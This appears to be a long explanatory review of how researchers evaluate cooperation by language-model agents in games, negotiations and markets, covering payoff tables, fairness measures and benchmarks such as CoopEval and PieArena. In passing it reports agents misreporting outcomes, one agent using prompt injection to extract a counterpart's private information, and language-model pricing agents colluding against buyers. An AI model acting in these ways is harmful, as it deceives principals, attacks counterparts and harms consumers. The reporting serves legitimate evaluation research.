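# Evaluating how well language-model agents cooperate in negotiation, conflict and other mixed-motive settings

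## The basic concepts: mixed motives, bargaining and language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a goal over several steps. People and companies have begun to let these agents buy goods, haggle over terms and deal with other people's agents. To test how well the agents cooperate, researchers put them into games, negotiations and simulated disputes and measure what each party ends up with. The vocabulary of these tests comes mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from the way business schools teach negotiation.

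### Between teamwork and competition

The tests take place in mixed-motive settings, where the parties can gain by working together but disagree about who should bear the burdens or take the gains. A buyer and a seller are in such a setting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out an agenda for the field, gives the example of two drivers. One wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. The other is willing to make room, but only if the first will keep moving and not stay in the lane. Both can benefit if the second driver has some reason to believe that the first will do so.

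Mixed-motive settings fall between pure competition and pure teamwork. In chess, Go or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In the card game Hanabi, which is pure teamwork, all players share one score. AI researchers have long had benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) for both extremes. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) argues that mixed-motive settings are closer to real social life and that existing benchmarks mostly miss them.

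*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the reason for a failure is less clear in mixed-motive games than in pure cooperation games. In a pure cooperation game, nobody has a reason to let the others down, so a failure can only be one of skill. In a mixed-motive game, the agent may have misunderstood the rules, expected betrayal, or understood everything and taken the larger payoff. Dafoe and colleagues want research on mixed motives alongside research on teamwork for a related reason, which is that trust, deception and commitment become problems only when interests diverge.

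### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard small model of a mixed-motive setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose once, simultaneously, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such games. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
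| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2. If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection gives A more points whatever B does, so game theorists say that it *strictly dominates* cooperation. In symbols, with u for A's payoff and x for B's choice, u(defect, x) > u(cooperate, x) for every x. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for B.

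Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each. That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. It is the only one in this game, since from any other cell at least one player would do better by switching to defection. Yet both players would get 2 if both cooperated. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A game in which each player does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do, is a social dilemma.

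Pareto comparisons rank 2, 2 above 1, 1, but they cannot rank 2, 2 against 3, 0, because A prefers 3, 0 and B prefers 2, 2. Calling mutual cooperation the best outcome of the game therefore requires another criterion, such as the total payoff (4 points against 3) or fairness.

The argument for defection also holds only if the payoffs include everything the players care about. If betraying a cooperator makes A feel bad enough to cancel 2 points, A's payoff for lone defection falls from 3 to 1, and cooperation becomes A's better reply to a cooperator. Defection no longer dominates, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Test designers therefore have to tell a model what goal to pursue. Tewolde and colleagues instruct every model to maximize its own points, then study the effect of adding a cooperation mechanism, such as repeated play or enforceable contracts, that can give even a selfish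 player a reason to cooperate.

### Bargaining

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates can end up with nothing because the other player can defect without their consent. Negotiators, by contrast, can talk and propose many different deals, and no deal takes effect until both accept it. Each can refuse any deal that is worse for them than walking away, so the difficulty is in finding a good agreement and dividing what it yields.

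Suppose Ana is selling a van to Ben. A dealer has offered Ana $6,000, and Ben could buy an equivalent van elsewhere for $8,000. These alternatives are their *fallbacks*, what each party gets without a deal. Negotiation textbooks call a fallback a BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A fallback determines a party's *reservation value*, the worst terms the party should accept, which is $6,000 for Ana and $8,000 for Ben. The prices between these two values form the *zone of possible agreement*.

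In *PieArena*, a benchmark built from exercises in MBA negotiation courses, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) define the zone to include only deals that leave both parties better off than their fallbacks, because someone who is indifferent may prefer to walk away and save the effort and risk. The zone can be empty. If Ben could get his equivalent van for $5,500, no price would suit both parties, and the right result would be no deal. Zhu and colleagues used such a case to screen models and kept only those that reliably walked away.

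With the original figures, any sale between $6,000 and $8,000 produces a *joint gain* of $2,000, the sum of what the two get above their fallbacks. A price of $7,500 gives Ana $1,500 of it and Ben $500, so Ana's *share* is 75% and Ben's is 25%. Changing the price changes the shares but not the joint gain. Negotiation teachers call bargaining over the shares *claiming value*. When price is the only issue, the parties can lose the joint gain only by failing to agree.

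Ana and Ben could also negotiate over a second issue, the van's removable shelving, which Ana could sell separately for $100 and Ben values at $600. If Ana leaves it in, the joint gain rises by $500 to $2,500. At a new price of $7,800, Ana comes out $1,700 ahead of her fallback and Ben $800 ahead of his, so both do better than they did at $7,500 without the shelving. This is called *creating value*, and it works because the two parties value the same thing differently.

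Differences in belief, like differences in preference, can make a deal better for both sides. In one PieArena scenario, an inventor licenses a health product to a firm and is privately much more confident than the firm that regulators will approve it. The inventor therefore values a bonus payable only on approval at more than the firm expects it to cost, so both may prefer the bonus to a larger payment up front.

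The two activities conflict. Ben has to reveal that he wants the shelving before Ana can think of leaving it in, but she can then ask for more money. An agent that discloses everything may help create a large joint gain but keep little of it. If it conceals everything, it may secure a large share, but of a small gain. Tests of negotiation therefore need to measure the joint gain and the agent's share separately.

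### What a language-model agent consists of

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds a scaffold, which is the code and prompts that pass it observations, store a record of earlier events and carry out the actions it chooses. In the design that Smith and colleagues describe, the scaffold processes each observation before passing it to the model. It may also keep a memory, do arithmetic or enforce logical rules. Some engineers use "harness" to mean the same thing, while others distinguish the two words. The resulting confusion prompted Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026).

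A test score measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, states. The scaffold can make a large difference. Zhu and colleagues gave models a scaffold with two added parts, one to track what the other side seemed to want and one to plan each round. In a job-offer negotiation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the average joint gain rose from 80% to 90% of the possible maximum. For GPT-5, which had already reached 96%, the same scaffold added one percentage point. Models ranked with one scaffold may therefore rank differently with another.

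### How a test in text runs

A PieArena negotiation follows the usual sequence. The software gives each agent a role, such as recruiter or job candidate, and instructions that the other agent can't see. These list how much each possible term is worth to that role and what it gets if there is no agreement (its fallback). The agents then exchange messages in ordinary language for up to six rounds. If they agree, each submits the final terms in a fixed, machine-readable format. The software checks that the two submissions match and converts the terms into a payoff for each side.

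The structured final step matters because an agent can describe a deal inaccurately. Anthropic distinguishes the *transcript*, the full record of an attempt, from the *outcome*, the state at the end. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In a negotiation, an agent may congratulate its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, on terms barely better than the fallback. A model's behaviour also varies between attempts, so testers run each scenario several times.

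A social dilemma needs a simpler setup. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gives the model the rules, the payoffs and the history of earlier rounds, then asks it to choose between two options. The options have neutral labels such as J and F, so the question doesn't contain the words "cooperate" and "defect". Open-ended text worlds such as Concordia, the simulator used by Smith and colleagues, are at the other extreme. In Concordia, an agent writes what it is trying to do, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens, sends the participants their observations and computes the scores.

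The tester must also choose the model's counterpart. In *self-play*, which Zhu and colleagues call mirror-play, copies of the same model fill every role. In *cross-play*, different models meet. The choice can reverse a ranking, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. In self-play, a program that always cooperates gets 2 points and a program that always defects gets 1. When the two meet, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. In bargaining, self-play can show how much joint gain a model finds with a partner like itself, but not how well it claims a share, since any advantage for one copy is a disadvantage for the other. Cross-play can show both if each model plays every role, because one role, such as recruiter, may be easier than another, such as candidate.

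### From Axelrod's tournaments to tests in natural language

Researchers studied cooperation between computer programs long before language models existed. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another over many rounds. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, but it won on total points because it got so many of the other programs to cooperate. Later researchers replaced hand-written strategies with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Melting Pot, a benchmark from DeepMind, tested such agents in simple video-game worlds with mixed motives. Its main contribution was to place agents among partners they had not trained with, since an agent can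 learn to cooperate well with its training partners but fail to cooperate with others.

The Concordia Contest of 2024 extended that idea to natural language. Language models also make it easier to compare the same agent across games. Tewolde and colleagues point out that earlier agents had to be built for one set of rules, so it was hard to say what "the same agent" would be under different rules. A language model can play by new rules when given a description of them. It can also make promises, threaten and persuade, which is impossible when the only move is to choose between two buttons. The drawback is that models are trained on a lot of text about the classic games. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect that this may be because the game is simple or appears often in the training text.

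### Why ordinary leaderboards reveal little

The public rankings people use to choose a model barely cover mixed-motive settings. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, none of which is a negotiation or a social dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues reviewed the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboards in April 2026 and found only two on multi-agent settings. Most leaderboard tasks give one model a problem and check the result against an answer or a list of criteria. A negotiation has no predetermined correct answer, because the result depends partly on the other side.

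The available evidence suggests that more capable models are not reliably more cooperative, so a general capability score is probably a poor proxy for cooperation. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models had similar rates of coordination in games where players' interests coincide, between 62% and 85%, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's.

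In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied a simpler case in which ten copies of a model had to pass one another information. The sender lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told every copy to maximize the group's revenue. Across eight models, group performance had almost no correlation (r = 0.16) with general ability, as measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the software answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the rest of the job. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and this was not a mixed-motive setting because senders lost nothing by sharing. The study does show that a capable model can be unwilling to help even when it has nothing to gain by refusing.

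Affonso's percentages also need careful interpretation because they measure how often a model cooperates, not how well. In the game above, a model that cooperates in every round scores zero if its partner always defects.

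## Deciding what counts as cooperative

An evaluator has to define cooperation before writing any scenarios, because the definition determines which agents rank highest. Suppose three programs each play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma above against a partner that always defects.

| Program | Rounds in which it cooperates | Its points | Partner's points | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
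| Always cooperate | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 3 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

Against a partner that always defects, "always cooperate" ranks first both on the number of cooperative moves and on the two players' combined points. "Always defect" ranks first on equality of results. Tit-for-tat ranks first on none of these measures, but it is the only one of the three programs that would cooperate with a willing partner and also protect itself against a defector.

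### Four definitions

The simplest definition calls an agent cooperative if it chooses the move that the game's designer labelled "cooperate". Affonso's cooperation rates use this definition. It is easy to apply, and it lets an evaluator compare many models on many games without deciding how to weigh one player's points against another's. But it rates an agent as fully cooperative even if the agent lets itself be exploited for ten rounds, and it counts tit-for-tat's retaliation as a failure, although the prospect of retaliation makes exploiting tit-for-tat unprofitable. It is also of little use in a negotiation, since no price for Ana's van is labelled "cooperate".

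A second approach is to measure joint welfare. Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation problems as situations in which agents look for ways to jointly improve their welfare. The usual measure is the sum of the payoffs, which works well for detecting deals that two negotiators missed. It fails in the table because each cooperative move takes 1 point from the giver and gives the partner 2, so an agent raises the total even when it is being exploited. In the van sale, the price doesn't change the joint gain, so an agent that sold the van for $6,001 would get full marks even though Ana would be only one dollar better off than if she had gone to the dealer. A sum also needs a common unit, such as dollars in the van sale, and two people in a custody dispute don't have one.

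Requiring a fair division would catch the $6,001 sale. But two agents can also achieve equality by walking away from each other, since both then gain nothing. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on $7,000 without the shelving, which gives each of them $1,000. If they include the shelving and settle on $7,300, Ana gains $1,200 and Ben $1,300. Both are better off, but the split is less equal, so a score based only on equality would rate the second deal lower. An evaluator who cares about fairness has to check first that the parties left no mutual gain behind, and then choose a standard of fairness, which is harder.

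Smith and colleagues adapt the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They define *cooperative intelligence* as the ability to achieve goals that represent mutual gains, in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of co-players. They want an agent's cooperation to hold up when non-cooperative strategies appear, to stay stable with cooperative partners, and to change only when a better pattern of cooperation is available.

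Varying the partners fixes much of the problem in the table. If each program also plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat, "always cooperate" and tit-for-tat each earn 20 points in that match, and "always defect" earns 12. Over the two matches, tit-for-tat now earns the most points for itself, with 29 against 22 for "always defect" and 20 for "always cooperate". But against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, "always defect" would earn 30 points and the other two 20, so a test full of such partners would favour "always defect" if it counted only the agent's own points.

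Smith and colleagues divide the possible strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones beforehand. The score is the proportion of agents in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies, rather than the points each agent earns, so there is no need to compare one party's welfare with another's. The method again relies on labels, but a label can now apply to a whole strategy, such as cooperating only with those who reciprocate, rather than to a single move, as in a simple count.

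Mutual gain is also a weak requirement. An agent that closes every deal but leaves each counterpart only a dollar above their fallback meets it every time. Two companies that agree to raise their prices meet it too. The mutual-gains definition is still the best of the four for a general test, because it is the only one that covers how an agent adapts to different partners, but it needs separate measures of how the parties divide the gain and how the deal affects outsiders.

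### Ability, willingness and obedience

A low score can mean that an agent couldn't find an outcome that benefits both sides or that it didn't try. Finding one takes capability, which includes noticing what the other side wants, working out what to ask for in return, and making credible promises. Disposition is how the agent chooses to use those skills. The distinction matters because better skills help an agent that wants to cooperate but can make an unwilling one better at exploiting others.

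The scenarios that Smith and colleagues call "cooperation-eliciting" mostly test capability. By design, the agent can reach its own goal only by finding and achieving mutual gains, so a completely selfish agent with good judgement should do well in them. To learn about disposition, an evaluator also needs scenarios where the agent could profit by taking advantage of someone, such as the last round of a repeated game with a trusting partner, when no punishment can follow.

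An evaluator can check capability separately by asking the model which deal would give the parties the most in total, or by removing the model's choice, as Yadav and colleagues did by having software answer requests for information automatically. A model that can identify the best joint outcome when asked but doesn't pursue it is either not disposed to cooperate or following its instructions.

Instructions are a third influence, and it is easy to mistake their effects in a test for those of the other two. A model told to maximize its own points, as in the study by Tewolde and colleagues, has to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. If it cooperates anyway, it has misunderstood the game or disregarded the instruction, and neither is clearly a good sign. If it defects, it is following the instruction, which reveals little about how it would treat a counterpart if its principal had left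 the choice open. The same goes for cooperation when a model is told to maximize the group's total.

An evaluator can separate these influences by running the same scenario with three briefs: one to maximize the model's own result, one to maximize the joint result, and a realistic one that states what the principal wants but not how to treat the other side. The joint brief shows whether the model can cooperate. The realistic one shows its default behavior, though even there the model has to guess what the principal would approve of. For example, some people who ask an agent to "get me a good price on this van" would want it to push the seller to the lowest possible price, and others wouldn't.

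### Why fairness has no neutral measure

Two agents that are able and willing to cooperate can still fail to do so because they disagree about what result is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Their smallest example is a version of a classic game in which two players want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. They can also toss a coin that both can see and go together to whichever concert it selects, which gives the first player 3 and the second 1.5 on average.

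| Outcome | First player | Second player | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The last three columns correspond to three *welfare functions*, which are rules for combining the parties' payoffs into a single measure of how good an outcome is. The utilitarian function adds the payoffs and ranks Bach highest. The egalitarian function takes the lower payoff and ranks Stravinsky highest. The Nash function multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without agreement (zero here) and ranks the coin toss highest. A fourth rule, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, is meant to give each party the same fraction of the most it could get. It also selects the coin toss, which gives both players 75% of their maximum.

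All four rules are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change the verdict. Impartiality rules out some demands. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, one outcome gives the first player 15 and the second player 10, and the other gives them 1 and 11. No impartial rule supports a second player who insists on the 11, because the first outcome has the higher total and is better for whoever does worse. Impartiality does not, however, settle the choice between Bach and Stravinsky.

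The other properties that theorists want in a welfare function don't settle the choice either. Tripling the second player's payoffs, as a change of currency might, makes the sum favour Stravinsky by 8 to 7. It doesn't change the Nash function's choice, because it multiplies every product by the same number. But under the Nash function, an increase in the available payoffs can leave one party worse off, and under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, an option that nobody chooses can affect the choice between the others. Each of the four lacks at least one property that another has, so choosing between them on these grounds requires deciding which property matters most.

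Stastny and colleagues trained small reinforcement-learning programs on four games. Two were social dilemmas with a single obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In these, programs trained separately usually cooperated when they met. The other two games had several reasonable ways to cooperate, and separately trained programs did slightly worse together even when they used the same welfare function, and much worse when they used different ones.

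In one of these games, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. Taking the shared coins together gave the highest total but favoured one player. One program followed a welfare function that penalised inequality, so it counted an occasional private coin for the disadvantaged player as compensation. Another program, which followed a different welfare function, classed some of these moves as defection and punished them. A human evaluator who labels moves in advance could easily make the same mistake and record an agent as selfish when it is following another defensible standard.

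As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave programs a set of acceptable norms instead of one. When a partner did something unexpected, the program first checked whether the behaviour fitted another norm in its set. If it did, the program picked a norm from the set again; if not, it punished the partner. Coordination failed only between programs whose sets had no norm in common. However, a program willing to accept either of two norms ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. An evaluator who rewards accommodation therefore also rewards exploitability, and no setting completely removes the trade-off between flexibility and resistance to exploitation.

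The experiments are small and old, and each program knew its partner's payoffs exactly. Language-model agents can explain which standard they are applying, and perhaps settle on one through discussion. But they usually have to guess what a deal is worth to the other side, which causes a problem even for agents that agree about fairness. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. Suppose both agents in the van sale want to split the gain equally. Ana's agent believes the van is worth $9,000 to Ben and asks for $7,500, halfway between that figure and her fallback of $6,000. Ben's agent puts the value at $7,200 and offers $6,600. The sale can fall through even though both agents are applying the same rule honestly. In Xie's model, verification restores trade only if it addresses the point in dispute. Here, evidence about the van's value might help,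 but proof that Ana's agent followed its rule wouldn't.

Human standards of fairness also vary. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), the plan for a research project by Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, cites a study of 15 populations, from Hadza foragers to wage workers in rural Missouri. In that study, people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. An evaluator who judged agents by local norms would therefore apply different standards in different places. Nor does a norm's long survival show that it is good, since the sanctions that sustain cooperation can also sustain harmful practices.

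What an evaluator can do is state which norms count as reasonable and give full credit for satisfying any of them. Stastny and colleagues score an outcome x as

score(x) = max over w in W of [w(x) − w(d)] / [w* − w(d)]

where W is the set of accepted welfare functions, d is the outcome if cooperation fails, and w* is the highest value of w that the players could reach. With the utilitarian and egalitarian functions in the set, meeting at either concert scores 1 and missing each other scores 0. The coin toss scores 0.9, because its total is 4.5 out of a possible 5. Add the Nash function and the coin toss also scores 1. The choice of norms doesn't disappear, but readers can see it and recompute the scores if they disagree.

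### What an agent owes its principal and its counterpart

So far the players have acted for themselves. An agent that bargains for Ana has a duty to her, and it may not give her money to Ben just because the result would score higher on a welfare function. Lawyers and brokers face a similar restriction, and in October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how they handle it. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of that report, cites two people with knowledge of the talks, who said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The tasks the company has in mind include haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and salary negotiations.

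Anthropic is considering a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It is also weighing how often an agent should check back with its principal, and how suspicious the agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The Chinese article *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that the company is studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

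In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees had Claude agents trade books for them. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. 凤凰网 reports that some of the cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their own principals had ranked lower so that nobody would go home without one. This can be defended as cooperation rather than a breach of duty, because the instructions permitted it and the principals gave up little. Colliander puts the ruthless agents' advantage at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that made the same sacrifice in a salary negotiation, without permission, would have failed the person it represented.

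Evaluators can borrow a legal standard for how an agent should treat its principal. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests agents against fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put another person's interests first. Its April 2026 run used 40 consumer and 7 business scenarios. Code can enforce some duties without testing the agent's character. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary software architecture can address several of agency law's concerns, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. A spending limit is easy to program, but a rule against misleading the other side is much harder.

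An agent owes its counterpart less than it owes the person it represents, but it still owes something. Ana's agent has no duty to reveal that the dealer offered $6,000, or to suggest a lower price than Ben is willing to pay. But it should not invent a rival buyer, agree to terms that it knows Ana won't honour, or attack Ben's agent. Colliander describes negotiation experiments by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School in which one agent attacked its counterpart with prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the other model would read, to try to make it disclose private information.

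Such duties work better as limits than as items in a total score. If honesty earned an agent 10 points out of 100, the agent could still raise its total with a sufficiently profitable lie. An evaluator can report breaches separately and compare the gains of agents that stayed within the limits. A signed mandate would help by recording what the principal authorized, although neither the counterpart nor anyone else affected by the deal has signed it.

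### When cooperation harms outsiders

Two sellers who compete for the same customers are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would earn more by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does than if both do. If they keep their prices high, they score well under every definition above that considers only the two players, because they chose the cooperative move, increased their joint payoff, possibly divided it equally, and achieved a mutual gain. Buyers lose what the sellers gain, plus the value of the purchases they no longer make, so total welfare in the market falls.

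Economists call this collusion, and sellers can do it without meeting. A seller can keep its price high as long as its rival does and cut it when the rival cuts, which is tit-for-tat. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on controlling collusion between language models, reviews earlier work in which simple learning programs arrived at prices above the competitive level without communicating. The stability of these prices depended on the timing of moves and on what each program could observe. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on language models also reached such prices without being told to collude.

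Collusion can take forms other than high prices. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which profit-seeking language models that could remember earlier rounds ran firms selling several products. The models divided the market so that each firm specialized, although they could not communicate directly. *Institutional AI* also summarizes work by Affonso in which a sales platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. This harms consumers without any agreement that a regulator could find. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments with groups of Claude agents.

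These agents may never discuss prices, so searching their messages for a conspiracy will miss some cases of collusion. The evaluator has to calculate competitive prices and compare them with the prices the agents set. This is feasible in a simulated market because the designer sets the costs and the demand. More generally, the test needs to assign payoffs to outsiders, even if they make no moves.

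Paired scenarios would show whether an agent takes outsiders into account. In one scenario, two villages share a well that will run dry unless both draw less water. In the other, two companies that sell water could both draw less to push up the price for their customers. The action and the players' payoffs can be identical in both. An agent that draws less in both scenarios has learned only to cooperate with its partner. A better agent would draw less from the shared well but compete in the water market.

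An agreement can leave outsiders worse off without wronging them. If Ben buys the van, another buyer misses out, as do a company's rivals when it wins a contract. The evaluator therefore needs a standard for which losses count as wrongs. Competition law provides one for prices. For other cases, the Centre for Human Progress suggests looking to philosophy, for example contractualism, the view that the morality of an act depends on whether everyone it affects could accept it. Outsiders are also poorly placed to complain, because they did not authorise any of the agents and may not know which ones caused the harm. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach anyone with the authority to put it right.

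## Testing agents in social dilemmas

The simplest test of cooperation is a small game played for points, which an evaluator can run thousands of times at little cost. The meaning of the result depends on the game, its wording, the number of rounds, what the players remember and whether they can talk to each other.

### What each choice reveals

The Prisoner's Dilemma tests whether a player will give up one point so that another gains two. For CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues added three games that test other things. In one, the public goods game, each of three players has 1 point and can keep it or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so a contributor gets back only half of their own point. Each player ends up with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. When the game repeats, a player who withholds a contribution to punish a free-rider also hurts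 the third player, a problem that doesn't arise in two-player games.

The trust game has unequal roles. An investor has already put $1 into a business and decides whether to add another $4. The business quadruples the money, and its owner decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to split the proceeds. If the investor adds the $4 and the owner shares, each gets $10. If the owner instead keeps everything, the owner gets $20 and the investor gets nothing. An investor who holds back may be willing to cooperate but doubt that the owner will share.

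In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. If both start at $5, one seller can gain $1 by dropping to $4. The rival then does better by dropping to $3, and the same reasoning leads both sellers to $2. The game therefore tests how many steps ahead a model looks. Because the game assigns no payoffs to customers, keeping the price at $5 counts as cooperation rather than collusion.

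Prompt wording matters most where it sets a goal. CoopEval prompts models to maximize their own points, while *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) gives them no goal. Omitting the goal reveals more about their default behaviour.

In a single-round game, players can't reward or punish each other later, so a model that understands the game and still cooperates is giving up some of its own payoff. The same is true of the last round when players know how many rounds there are, and careful reasoning can then lead them to defect in every round. If both players will defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and so on back to the start. Affonso told models that they would play ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6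 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, compared with the usual 10% to 20% for people.

Those averages also depend on the partners. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. Some of the opponents in Affonso's tests were programs that always defect, and the same model would have had a higher cooperation rate with fewer of these programs.

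The amount of game history in a prompt can distort a result. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2 play 100 rounds against a program that always defects. When the prompt contained the whole history, the model learned to defect within about ten rounds, then gradually returned to cooperating, and cooperated fully after round 50. When the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. A tester who used only the full history could have mistaken the return to cooperation for forgiveness. Fontana and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 favoured positive words and handled long prompts badly. To catch such failures, they quizzed each model on the rules, past moves and running totals, and revised the prompt until the answers were mostly right.

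Talk can't make cooperation the better move in a one-round dilemma, because a promise with no penalty for breaking it leaves the payoffs unchanged. In a repeated game, talk can help agents settle on a plan. It also gives the evaluator a record of promises to compare with the agents' moves.

### How CoopEval makes cooperation pay

CoopEval runs each of the four games unchanged and then with an added cooperation mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. The benchmark counts six models because it includes Gemini both with and without reasoning, meaning working through intermediate steps before answering. In all the games except those with changing partners, the researchers tried every combination of models in every role, three times each. The study included more than 50,000 decisions in total. Three runs are too few to judge a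 single pairing, so the findings rest on averages over many pairings.

The first mechanism is repetition. The same players meet again with a probability of 0.8 after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. Suppose both follow *grim trigger*, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 points per round. One who defects now gets 3 points once and 1 point in each later round. Let δ be the probability of another round. Weighting each round by the chance that it takes place gives these expected totals:

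cooperate: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

defect: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. At CoopEval's value of 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7. The punishment doesn't have to be permanent, because a defector would gain 1 point and then lose about 1.95 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) over three rounds of punishment.

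In the reputation setting, players get a new partner each round, so the victim of a defection usually can't retaliate in person. Instead, each player sees the new partner's recent record. CoopEval has one version that shows only the partner's own matches and another that also shows the records of the partner's past opponents, so that the player can tell whether a defection was a betrayal or a punishment.

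A game-theoretic mediator is a third party that can choose moves for players who delegate to it, using a rule everyone knows in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Under this rule, with players A and B, A never does worse by delegating than by acting independently. If B delegates, A gets a payoff of 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting independently, because the mediator would then defect for B. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for A, which is A's best move anyway.

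In a contract, players agree beforehand on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a player who defects pays the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, and a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0 + 2 = 2. A gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does.

The models have to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposes one, then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The software selects the proposal with the most votes, breaking ties at random. A contract takes effect only if every player then signs it.

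### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that these mechanisms can work in principle. If a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and an outcome that every player prefers to it, such as mutual cooperation, then the modified game has a *subgame perfect equilibrium* with the payoffs of the better outcome. There, no player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, including points that the players never expect to reach, so all threats are credible. For repetition and reputation, the result requires that another round be likely enough.

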